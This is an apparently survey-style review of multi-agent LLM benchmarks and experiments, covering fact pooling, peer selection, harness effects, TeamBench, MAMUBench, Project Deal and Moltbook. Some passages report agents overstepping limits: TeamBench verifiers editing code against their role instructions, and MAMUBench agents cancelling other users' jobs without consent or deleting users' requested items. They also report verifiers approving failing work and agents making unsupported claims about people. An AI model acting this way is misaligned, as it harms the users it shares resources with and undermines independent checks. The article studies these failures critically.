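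A more serious problem is that the private facts in HiddenBench are nearly always the useful ones. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5 7B chose correctly 91.3% of the time when given only the private facts and 5.6% of the time when given only the shared facts. Its accuracy was 21.5 percentage points higher with the private facts alone than with all the facts. An agent could therefore do well on this benchmark by trusting whichever facts the fewest members know, without weighing the evidence.

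Imel and colleagues built CrossProfile to separate a fact's rarity from its usefulness. Its supporting, misleading and irrelevant facts can each be shared or private, while their wording stays the same. They then gave a decision-maker a limited selection of facts. On HiddenBench, Qwen reached 88.2% accuracy with the rarest facts and 42.1% with a random selection. On CrossProfile, it scored 64.0% with the rarest facts and 64.5% with a random selection. Choosing rare facts can thus work well on a hidden profile but offer no benefit over random selection when a fact held by only one agent is as likely to mislead as to help.

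Imel and colleagues also found that models gave more weight to a fact when a label showed that many agents held it. In the classic hidden-profile arrangement, removing or shuffling these labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. So even a complete record of the facts can mislead models if it shows how many agents held each one. In free discussions, though, most of the harm occurred during the discussion, before the decision-maker weighed the facts. A decision-maker that read the full transcript did worse than one that read nothing, which fits the finding that HiddenBench agents don't mention the decisive facts.

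### Newer models and better protocols

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) ran all 65 HiddenBench tasks with four copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a newer but still fairly small model.

| How the agents communicated | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 36.9 |
| Debate, two rounds | 68.8 |
| Debate, three rounds, with a hint that the agents hold different facts | 84.1 |
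| Each agent forwards its own private facts | 95.9 |
| One agent with all the facts and an equal token budget | 94.2 |

Two rounds of ordinary debate did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the original study, and far better than the old average of 30.1%, so the original failure is not a fixed property of language models. But debate fell 25 points short of an agent with all the facts, and with the same model, the shared board did far worse than debate. The prompts also differed from those of Li and colleagues, so some of the improvement over older models may come from the harness.

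Forwarding facts closed the gap completely. It used about as many tokens as 6.2 independent answers, compared with 8.8 for two rounds of debate. However, this method relies on knowing which facts are private. In the contract review, Agent C would have had to realise that nobody else had read clause 27. A developer who divides up the documents knows this and can tell the agents.

Training also helped. He and colleagues had four copies of Qwen3.5-9B discuss newly generated hidden-profile tasks, then trained the model on the messages that passed automatic checks. They repeated this with the improved model, and after five rounds, groups scored 88.6% on 200 such tasks, up from 50.9%. An agent alone with its own facts always stayed below 18%, so the groups improved by pooling facts better, not by guessing better. The final score is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same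 200 tasks to choose between versions of the model.

### When the facts arrive but the answer is wrong

Agents that state every fact in a HiddenBench task have nearly solved it, because combining four sentences is easy. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests problems where the information is harder to combine. Each agent receives part of a data set, and the agents must work out a result that depends on all of it, such as the largest number, a running total or a fully sorted list. The researchers ran the benchmark's 30 problems with 2 to 100 agents, three ways of communicating and three open models, for 1,620 runs in total.

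DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. DeepSeek's rate fell from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100, but the amount of data grew with the number of agents, so the problems would also have become harder for a single agent. A single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data for a two-agent problem succeeded 89% of the time. Pairs of GPT-OSS-120B agents did much worse, though the paper gives conflicting figures of 34% and 62%.

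Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but fail at combining the information. The apparent conflict with the HiddenBench diagnosis arises because the benchmarks remove different obstacles. Silo-Bench prompts describe the structure of the problem, so agents have good reason to expect that others hold the rest of the data, but they still have to do a long calculation. Chu and Shen saw a similar failure when they sent a complete table of 1,024 entries to a Qwen model, which read off the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. When allowed more reasoning, it got all 25 right.

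The evidence for the Silo-Bench conclusion is also mixed. In the logs that Liu and colleagues classified, the most common problem was agents submitting an answer before hearing from enough of the others, which occurred in 37% of runs. Calculation errors after all the data had arrived occurred in 29%. The other main argument is that partial credit was much higher than full success, at 88.0% against 62.0% for DeepSeek on the easiest problems. But an agent that has heard from 90 of 100 others may come close to the right answer and earn partial credit without having all the data.

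### Choosing whom to ask

In a large group, an agent can't read everyone's messages and has to choose whose to read. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) starts with the simplest case, in which an agent had to send each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. The agent saw each peer's record and was told in the prompt that a peer with few attempts might need more testing. Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one peer early and stay with it, even when it was the worse one.

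A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) avoids this by giving a bonus to peers it has seldom tried. After t rounds, it picks the peer with the highest value of

share of right answers + √(ln t / n)

where n is the number of times it has asked that peer. Suppose that after 20 rounds Peer A has been right 10 times out of 16 and Peer B once out of 4. Peer A scores 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06 and Peer B scores 0.25 + 0.87 = 1.12, so the algorithm gives Peer B another chance.

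Qwen2.5 7B had one peer that was right 60% of the time and another that was right 40% of the time, and in half of its runs it ended up relying mainly on the worse one. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt cut this to 23.3% of runs. Supplying the calculated scores cut it to zero, because the model could follow the strategy but couldn't reliably calculate the scores itself.

Choi and colleagues then split facts among ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B. Each question came with ten passages, two of which contained the evidence, and each agent received one passage. In each of five rounds, every agent chose one peer, read its answer and revised its own. They compared several ways of choosing peers, including MACE, an algorithm that learns from experience which peers are worth reading and, like UCB, adds a bonus for peers whose value is uncertain. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers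 after the last round.

| How agents chose a peer | While MACE was learning | On new questions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decided, with a prompt to explore | 22.6 | 24.3 |
| Always the same neighbour | 27.0 | 24.7 |
| At random | 27.3 | 23.8 |
| MACE without the bonus | 21.0 | 19.3 |
| MACE | 31.3 | 26.9 |

The agents' own choices were worse than random ones on the first set of questions and about equal on the second. The researchers reassigned the passages for every question, so no peer was consistently the right one to ask, yet many agents kept asking the same one. The exploration bonus clearly matters, since MACE did worst of all without it. MACE's practical benefit is less certain, because it learned from rewards based on the correct answers, which a working system often lacks, and it beat random choice by only 3.1 points on new questions.

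Some newer agents can arrange for one member to collect all the facts. In one HiddenBench experiment, He and colleagues let each agent either read a single message or give that right to another agent. In about a third of runs, the Qwen3.8-27B agents gave one member enough of these rights to read every fact, and average accuracy rose from 49.6% to 67.7%. Five other models, including gpt-oss-120b, rarely or never did this and gained less than four percentage points. A group with a reader appointed in advance scored 86.3% and used about half as many tokens as agents that had to negotiate.

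## From a benchmark score to a claim about a deployed system

In the original HiddenBench experiment, groups of agents scored 30.1% on average. A developer might conclude that a team of agents reviewing contracts will usually fail to pool its facts. That inference depends on four premises:

1. The score measures the named ability.
2. The score belongs to the agents and not to the harness around them.
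3. The score predicts results on new tasks.
4. The deployment resembles the test in the ways that matter.

If one of them is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the score gives much less reason to believe it.

### Whether the score measures the named ability

HiddenBench's default score partly measures whether agents suspect that their information differs, and persuasion tests agree only weakly with one another. Task success raises the same problem, even though it seems easier to measure.

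In τ-bench, a customer service agent changes flight bookings or retail orders for a customer, usually played by another LLM. Software then checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that the software marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the runs marked as successes.

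Neither the software's score nor people's judgments are always better. A customer may not notice that the agent broke a company rule, and the software may reject a valid solution that differs from the expected one. A company worried about its records needs the software's score, while one worried about losing customers needs people's judgments.

### What the harness contributes

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a test with a fixed harness to a wind tunnel. Engineers can compare two wings in the same airflow, but the result holds only for that airflow. If each developer brings its own harness, the test compares whole systems, and a higher score doesn't show that the model is better. A company that deploys exactly the system it tested doesn't need the second premise, because its claim is about the model and harness together.

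*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) introduces MAFBench, which measures how much the harness matters. It compares nine frameworks, the software packages developers use to build agent systems, and mostly keeps the model fixed. GPT-4o-mini took half a second to answer "What is 2+2?" when asked directly, and 30.6 seconds through Concordia, a framework for social simulations. A minimal version of Concordia's design, written for the study, also took about half a second, so the delay came from Concordia's implementation of the design.

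Memory scores also varied widely. With gpt-oss-20b, overall scores on MemoryAgentBench ranged from 6.1 to 23.8%, depending on the framework and its settings. Changing one setting accounted for much of this range, as one framework rose from 6.1 to 20.6% when the researchers let it replay more of the recent text. Replacing the model with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the best configuration raised the score from 23.8 to 30.8%. Orogat and colleagues conclude that a stronger model doesn't change the ranking of the frameworks, but they tried Haiku in only one configuration, so their results can't show this.

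CrewAI, one of the frameworks, can prompt the model to write a plan in a fixed format before it starts work. The table shows how this affected accuracy on 100 mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct without a plan (%) | Correct with CrewAI's plan (%) | Replies that broke the format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 72 | 50 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80 | 48 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86 | 60 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 93 | 0 |
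| Claude Opus 5 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

Orogat and colleagues attribute the weaker models' losses mainly to formatting errors. But GPT-4.1 lost 26 points without any formatting errors, so something else about the plan must also matter. The newest models lost almost nothing, although planning made Claude Opus 5 about nine times slower.

#### Who did the work

In most multi-agent systems, a prompt assigns each agent a role, but nothing stops the agent from doing another agent's job. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) enforces the roles with file permissions. A planner reads the full requirements but can't edit anything. An executor edits the files and runs commands but sees only a short brief. A verifier compares the work with the requirements and approves or rejects it. The benchmark has 851 task templates, most of them from real bug reports.

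In 400 valid runs on 25 of the tasks, teams with enforced roles and teams with roles set only by prompts had similar pass rates, with no statistically significant difference. But verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when only a prompt told them not to, and 72 times when roles were enforced. The agents with prompted roles also shared their tools and message history, so permissions may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pass rate alone would have been poor evidence that three agents had done three separate jobs, which matters to a company that wants an independent check on its agents' work.

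The verifiers were also unreliable. Another experiment tried small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in every combination of roles. When verifiers gave a verdict on a submission that had failed the automatic checks, they approved it 49.4% of the time. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Including runs in which the verifier never gave a verdict lowers the overall rate to 22.3%. MultiAgentBench and other benchmarks that use an LLM to decide whether agents have reached a milestone could have the same weakness.

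#### Who played the user

The model that plays the user is also part of the harness. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are averages of three runs, so the size of the nine-point gap is uncertain. The agent may have done better with the newer models because they are more capable or because they had seen the tasks in training.

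### Forecasting results on new tasks

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts results on new tasks or in real use. For a ranking, researchers can measure it as the correlation between the agents' ranking on the benchmark and their ranking on other tasks.

Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, compared public and hidden rankings from a competition in which multi-agent systems handled industrial maintenance, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. Every entry ran on Llama 3 70B. Competitors improved the plan in the planning track and how the agents carried it out in the execution track. Each entry received a public score on 11 scenarios and a hidden score on 11 others, which involved new types of equipment. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among the 20 planning teams and −0.13 among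 the 13 execution teams. The team that led the public execution ranking scored 72.7% on the public scenarios and 45.5% on the hidden ones, equivalent to eight and five scenarios out of 11.

The execution result is weak evidence that rankings don't transfer. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. With only 11 scenarios, the score of a system that solves 54% of such problems in the long run has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points from chance. Even two short tests of the same kind of equipment might have ranked the teams differently.

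#### A proposal to rank agents by transfer

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, June 2026) proposes to rank agents by how well their results transfer. It draws on the competition, seven earlier papers and fourteen studies with about 6,000 judged runs. The studies all concern industrial maintenance, and nearly all extend one benchmark, AssetOpsBench. The paper suggests three tests of transfer:

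- Criterion A uses held-out scenarios from the same benchmark. Failing this test is serious, but passing it shows little.
- Criterion B uses a different type of task, for example ranking agents on chillers and then testing them on hydraulic pumps.
- Criterion C keeps the tasks but changes their wording, equipment names or dates, or adds irrelevant details.

A correlation describes a benchmark as a whole, so it can't rank individual agents. For that, the paper proposes a score:

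PV = α × M − β × S − γ × Q

M is the agent's average on the benchmark, S is how much its rank varies across the three tests, and Q is how much its results vary between scenarios. The weights α, β and γ have not yet been specified. As written, the formula penalises an agent for changing rank even if it moves up.

Patel and colleagues also set four conditions that would have to hold for their position to count as well supported:

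- The correlation between benchmark rank and later rank is below 0.85 on at least two of the three criteria.
- The benchmark's top three agents drop out of the top five in at least 10% of held-out splits.
- Agents with higher averages tend to have less stable results (a correlation above 0.2).
- The new score and the ordinary average pick different top tens (an overlap below 0.85).

They promise to publish a refutation if a controlled experiment fails these conditions. The first condition is too easy to meet, because noise in the rankings lowers the correlation between them. If both rankings have a reliability of 0.8, their expected correlation is only 0.8 even when the agents' abilities transfer perfectly.

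The fourteen studies show that an average can hide large differences. In one of them, the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings but 42.7% for motors, and it fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the questions used the vague phrasing of a human operator. However, if every agent's pass rate fell by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same, so such results don't show that using the proposed score would lead to choosing better agents.

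Patel and colleagues haven't run the experiment that would test that claim, so it remains a proposal. They describe the fourteen studies as unpublished reports. They also have no data linking any ranking to outcomes in deployed systems, such as how often operators override an agent.

### How deployment differs from the test

Seven differences between tests and deployments come up repeatedly, and most of them could push a result in either direction.

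Companies usually deploy a newer generation of models than those in published tests, so published failure rates tend to be too high for deployed systems. On HiddenBench, ordinary debate with a newer model scored more than twice the original average. A team's advantage over a single agent may also shrink as models improve. On the fifth of TeamBench tasks where single agents scored lowest, teams scored 15.7 points higher, but on the three-fifths where single agents did best, teams scored 7 to 10 points lower. Luck probably explains part of this pattern, because Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks by the same single-agent scores that they then compared with the teams' scores. An unlucky single-agent run can therefore put a task in the lowest group and also inflate the team's gain on it.

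The effect of adding agents depends on the task. In MAFBench, when the whole group had to agree, only networks that linked every agent to every other succeeded consistently at sizes from 4 to 100. When each agent only had to choose a different colour from its neighbours, groups of 100 still succeeded 81 to 98% of the time on three types of sparse network. A test with four agents may therefore overestimate how well a large group will do when the task needs everyone's information, and may underestimate it when a reliable check can pick out one right answer from many attempts.

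Mixing models can help if they make different mistakes, or hurt if a weak model misleads a strong one. One mixed team in TeamBench passed 26.7% of tasks, compared with 22.7% for an all-Anthropic team that cost almost twice as much. But when Kim and colleagues ranked all 27 combinations on three versions of the tasks, the rankings correlated at only 0.09 to 0.28, so a good result for one combination is a poor guide to which combination to deploy.

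Agents usually do worse with real people than with simulated users. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite and gave more details at the start. 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

The gap depends on who the user is. On 18 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Real users sometimes raise the score. On tasks where the agent had failed all five attempts with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants in the United States.

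People can also narrow the gap between models. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions into conversations between people and a chatbot. Alone, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B. Its lead shrank to 9 points when people used the chatbots, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. People sometimes left out part of the question, but they also caught some of the chatbots' mistakes, of which Llama made more.

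The stakes in these studies were low. ChatBench paid a bonus of ten cents per correct answer. In a small TeamBench study where one person worked with two agents, the median session lasted three minutes and 16 of 17 ended in approval. Someone liable for the result might check more carefully, which would make deployment safer than the test. But higher stakes make each remaining error more harmful, so the same error rate may be acceptable for draft emails but not for payments.

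Errors have more time to accumulate in longer jobs. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a 10-step job succeeds 90% of the time and a 200-step job only 13%. But agents also have more chances to notice mistakes and reuse earlier work in a long job. In one of the fourteen maintenance studies, later turns ran about four times as fast as the first because agents reused earlier results.

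Finally, most tests require every agent to reply in every round, whereas a deployed agent may be free to ignore messages, as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Required replies give agents more chances to influence one another, so these tests probably overstate conformity and persuasion in systems where replies are optional. They may also overstate how well a group shares facts, because agents that stay silent don't share what they know.

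### What a controlled test can establish

A test can be useful even if its failure rate doesn't carry over to a deployed system. A single failure refutes a claim that the failure can't happen. Changing one condition at a time can also reveal the cause of a failure, as it did when HiddenBench agents had to state all their facts.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) used this approach on a TeamBench task in which the whole team may run only 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, and teams that could see the running total exceeded it in four of five. No team exceeded it when the harness refused the 21st command, but that result was certain in advance. The second result is more informative because it shows that not knowing the total can't have been the main cause of the overruns. Five runs can't establish how often other teams would exceed a limit, but they give developers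 a reason to enforce shared limits in software.

Some causes of failure affect any model, however strong. Heng proves that if several situations look identical to the agents but require different actions, no amount of reasoning or discussion can guarantee the right action. With three equally likely situations and no action that suits more than one, the best possible success rate is one in three. In an experiment of this kind, a model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the deciding event. When the event was hidden, the methods Heng tried, including longer reasoning and voting, solved 12 to 17. The proven limit applies to a deployed system only if its agents lack the same kind of information.

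The main cause of failure in a test may matter less in practice. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the customer more often caused the problem. Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers use simulated users to compare many agents, repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and report whether the ranking holds.

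### A claim that is too strong

Suppose the company with the supply contract has added a verifier agent to check its lead agent's reports. In TeamBench, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points across 155 tasks. The company concludes that verifier agents make teams worse, so it should remove its own.

The partial score gives credit for each automatic check the work passes. It doesn't measure how often a team delivers a seriously wrong result, which is what the company wants its verifier to prevent.

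The result also depends on the model and the harness. Gemini 3 Flash filled every role in this experiment, and its verifiers approved bad work more often than any other model's. TeamBench doesn't let agents discuss a rejected submission over several rounds, so a verifier that can send a report back with questions might be more useful.

The experiment does not show that the loss would recur on legal documents. TeamBench's tasks mostly concern software and data, where a program can grade the result. The company may also use a newer model, and a lawyer may read the report before anyone acts on it.

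The evidence supports a narrower claim: "When Gemini 3 Flash filled every role in TeamBench, teams without a verifier had an average partial score 5.5 points higher than teams with one. Verifiers running on three small models often approved work that failed automatic checks. We should test how often our own verifier approves reports with known errors before we decide whether to keep it."

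## What tests in live and shared settings have found

The agents in TeamBench all work on one job with one set of requirements. Many deployed agents will instead act for different people who share a calendar, a codebase or a budget. Tests with simulated users can show why agents fail in such settings, but the researchers decide how often the users' interests clash. Researchers have less control in experiments with real people or on a live platform, so these show more of what agents do unprompted and less about why they do it. Records of deployed systems show what happened in real use, but there is usually nothing to compare it with.

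### An agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built four environments in which simulated users make everyday requests that compete for a shared resource. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other. All the environments except the merge queue form a benchmark called MAMUBench, which contains 74 of the 77 scenarios.

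In the budget environment, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers run jobs overnight on a token budget that is too small for all of them. In the merge queue, four users each want a code change accepted before a release, but there isn't enough testing capacity for every change. In the clinic, the agents of 17 to 52 callers deal with a fully booked calendar, so an urgent patient can get an appointment only if an agent rebooks a routine patient for another time. In the group order, personal assistants for 4, 8 or 16 users fill a shared food cart or book a trip, and one user has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

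The table gives percentages for the two models that ran in all four environments.

| Environment | Measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | Value of accepted changes, relative to the best possible | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
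| Group order | Special request honoured | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

Teams also tended to do worse than a coordinator with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-Max, but the size of the gap depended on the task. When each clinic patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, Terra's teams scored 89.6% and its coordinator scored 89.9%. When the same kind of facts arrived over two to five calls, the teams scored 44.9% and the coordinator scored 70.2%.

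Removing messages between agents lowered Opus 5 teams' score from 30% to 7% in the budget environment. In the clinic, where agents can also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams scored higher without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%).

### What the agents did

In one budget scenario, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is only 100 million. One user's results go to an executive review on Monday, while another user says her jobs can wait until Friday. All the jobs start automatically and need about 15 hours at their planned speed, but the budget runs out after about five hours if they all keep running. Almost nothing finishes unless an agent cancels or pauses some of them.

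The share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole drop.

The software let any agent cancel anyone's jobs. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without the consent of those users' agents 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can score high even when its agents act in ways that some users would strongly object to.

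In the group orders, 65 to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, included at least one edit that went against the special request, such as deleting the item the user had asked for. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 agents also made unsupported claims about people in 58% and 53% of runs, respectively. Another copy of Opus 5 identified these claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human readers' judgments.

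In at least 94% of completed orders, someone had sent the special request to the ordering agent before it placed the order, but the request was in that agent's context window in only 47 to 67% of cases. The harness delivers messages between turns, so an agent could place the order while a message was still waiting to be delivered. The order met the request in 56 to 68% of cases when the agent had the request in context and in 19 to 36% when it didn't.

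In the clinic, Opus 5 teams missed some patients' deadlines when facts arrived over several calls. In 80% of these cases, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run, but the agent that last acted for the patient had them all in 57%. Opus 5 agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered an alternative, such as a place on a waiting list.

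### Fixes that did not carry over

Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own raised the scores of Claude teams of every size in the budget environment. In the group orders, letting only a lead place the order made no detectable difference. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed. With a lead, 47.4% of Opus 5's reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5% of reruns with no change. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 29.4% and 30.3%.

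The two leads had different roles, which probably explains much of the contrast. The budget lead had to decide which jobs mattered most, and its instructions told it to spend tokens where they would do the most good. The order lead only had sole control over placing the order, and it could still do so with messages unread. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked far better, with 73.1% of Opus 5's reruns and 62.3% of Sonnet 5's honouring the request.

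Instructions also helped more in the clinic than in the group orders. In the clinic, three added instructions told agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to use information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. House rules for the group orders raised success from 44% to 58% and from 37% to 61%. One rule for food orders told agents to leave other people's items alone unless those people's agents had agreed, but more than 90% of the edits that damaged another user's order still came before any message from that user's agent.

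With the best fixes, teams sometimes outperformed the coordinator, but these comparisons favour the teams because they had better instructions. The budget lead was told to rank jobs by value, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". In the clinic, the coordinator didn't get the added instructions. With equally good instructions, the coordinator might have stayed ahead.

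The users in all four environments are simulated, and their requests are scripted. In one food order, all four users are in meetings until about seven and tell their agents not to wait for them. A real person might look at the cart and object. Real users might also withhold some information from the coordinator, which in that scenario can read everyone's notes, including files about their health. Paliskara and colleagues set budgets and timetables so that requests would conflict. Their results show that separate agents can do worse than one and suggest some reasons, but they can't show how often this happens outside the test.

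Agents are already used in shared settings. In their November 2026 summary, Paliskara and colleagues cite a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to one group cart, and products from Slack and OpenAI that put agents into spaces shared by a team.

### Agents that trade for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed the employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then advertised and haggled on Slack for a week without consulting the employee. Anthropic ran four copies of the market and afterwards told participants which one's deals would be honored. In that market, where every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

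In two of the other markets, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average. Across all four markets, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are sizeable, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

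Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated both models' deals about 4 for fairness on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time, but the group is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus.

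Anthropic's experiment shows that agents can complete trades that people then honour. It provides less evidence about whether the agents did well as a group, because Anthropic didn't compare the market with a single agent matching buyers and sellers, or with employees haggling for themselves. The participants were also volunteers dealing with colleagues, and nobody exchanged goods on the terms that Haiku agents had negotiated.

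### Questions posted on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that works much like Reddit, launched in January 2026. Most of its agents use OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer. For the *Superminds Test* (April 2026), researchers posted tasks on Moltbook through accounts that looked like ordinary agents' accounts and observed what other agents did.

The tasks had three tiers. The top tier, joint reasoning, used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The middle tier, information synthesis, used 103 school arithmetic problems split into pieces. A post might ask how many points a basketball player scored in her career, while separate comments gave the number of years she played (four), her games per year (40) and her points per game (21). The bottom tier, basic interaction, had 50 counting games in which an agent only had to reply with the next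 number.

| Tier | Posts | Posts with a comment from another agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 2,158 | 35 (1.6%) | A comment gave the right answer on 4 questions |
| Split arithmetic | 103 | 10 (9.7%) | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Counting | 50 | 15 (30.0%) | 6 of 17 comments continued the count correctly |

Agents on Moltbook ignored 98.4% of the hard questions, so their score on the full set had to be close to zero. Working alone with extended reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% of these questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%.

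The 35 questions that drew comments allow a fairer comparison. An LLM judge read each whole thread and found that three had reached the right answer (8.6%). GPT-5.2 got five of the same questions right (14.3%) and Sonnet 4.6 got seven (20.0%). Both models' leads over the threads were small, and they shrank when the researchers ran the models again for another experiment. GPT-5.2 then got three right, the same as the threads, and Sonnet got six. These results don't show that the threads did better than a single model, and they are only weak evidence that the threads did worse.

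The researchers also tested whether reading the comments helped models answer the questions. They removed comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models along with the question. In the results table, accuracy rose for three models, stayed the same for one and fell for five, although its caption lists four rises and four falls. Each change was one to four questions. Another LLM judge classed 76.5% of the comments as superficial or irrelevant and found correct reasoning in only 3.6%, so the models had little to use.

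The arithmetic results look much better, with 11 correct answers in 12 attempts, but the sample is small and includes only agents that chose to reply, which may have been more capable or attentive than the rest. The researchers' own accounts had also already posted every fact, so the agents did not have to share facts with each other, the step at which HiddenBench groups usually failed.

### Ability or attention

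*Superminds Test* concludes that scale alone doesn't produce collective intelligence. Whether ignored posts are evidence for this depends on why the agents ignored them.

Moltbook's design gives agents little reason to answer each other's posts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it. The agent looks at its feed, may comment or write a post, and then stops. It gets no reward for solving a problem, and it can't answer posts that don't appear in its feed.

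Attention on the network is also uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and found that attention to a post fades over time much as it does in human communities. A new account that posts an exam question may get no reply on a human forum either, but the researchers didn't test this.

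Moltbook's checklist seems to influence agents' behaviour more than their own judgment does. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes between late January and early March 2026. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, also found that they responded strongly to social rewards. If Moltbook added "answer one open question" to the checklist, many of the ignored posts might get replies.

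The test posts may also have been less attractive than ordinary ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 6.7 million comments on 1.3 million posts, or about five per post, but this average is only a rough guide because about a third of the comments appeared on a single day. The *Superminds Test* paper measures the depth of ordinary threads and the quality of their replies, but not how many ordinary posts get no reply. Without that figure for the same days, we can't tell whether agents avoided the test questions in particular.

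On the other hand, a feed that hides questions is part of the system, so a test of whether Moltbook can solve problems should count an ignored question as a failure, whatever the cause. Laboratory tests that require replies can't detect this failure, because they measure only how often a group succeeds once its members take part. On the split arithmetic problems, 92% of attempts were right, but at most 10 of the 103 problems could have received a right answer.

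The feed can't be the only reason that agents stay passive. In MAMUBench's budget environment, each agent had a user with jobs at stake, tools to manage those jobs and a direct way to message the other agents. In the largest Sonnet 5 teams, nine out of ten agents still did nothing. A laboratory test can therefore show low participation if it lets agents stay idle.

Even when Moltbook's agents reply, they rarely have the exchanges that debate benchmarks study. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads and that 85.6% of conversations had no replies to replies. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also describes engagement as fast but shallow, with much duplicated text. An agent that comments once and leaves can't be persuaded by a reply or correct a mistake in its comment.

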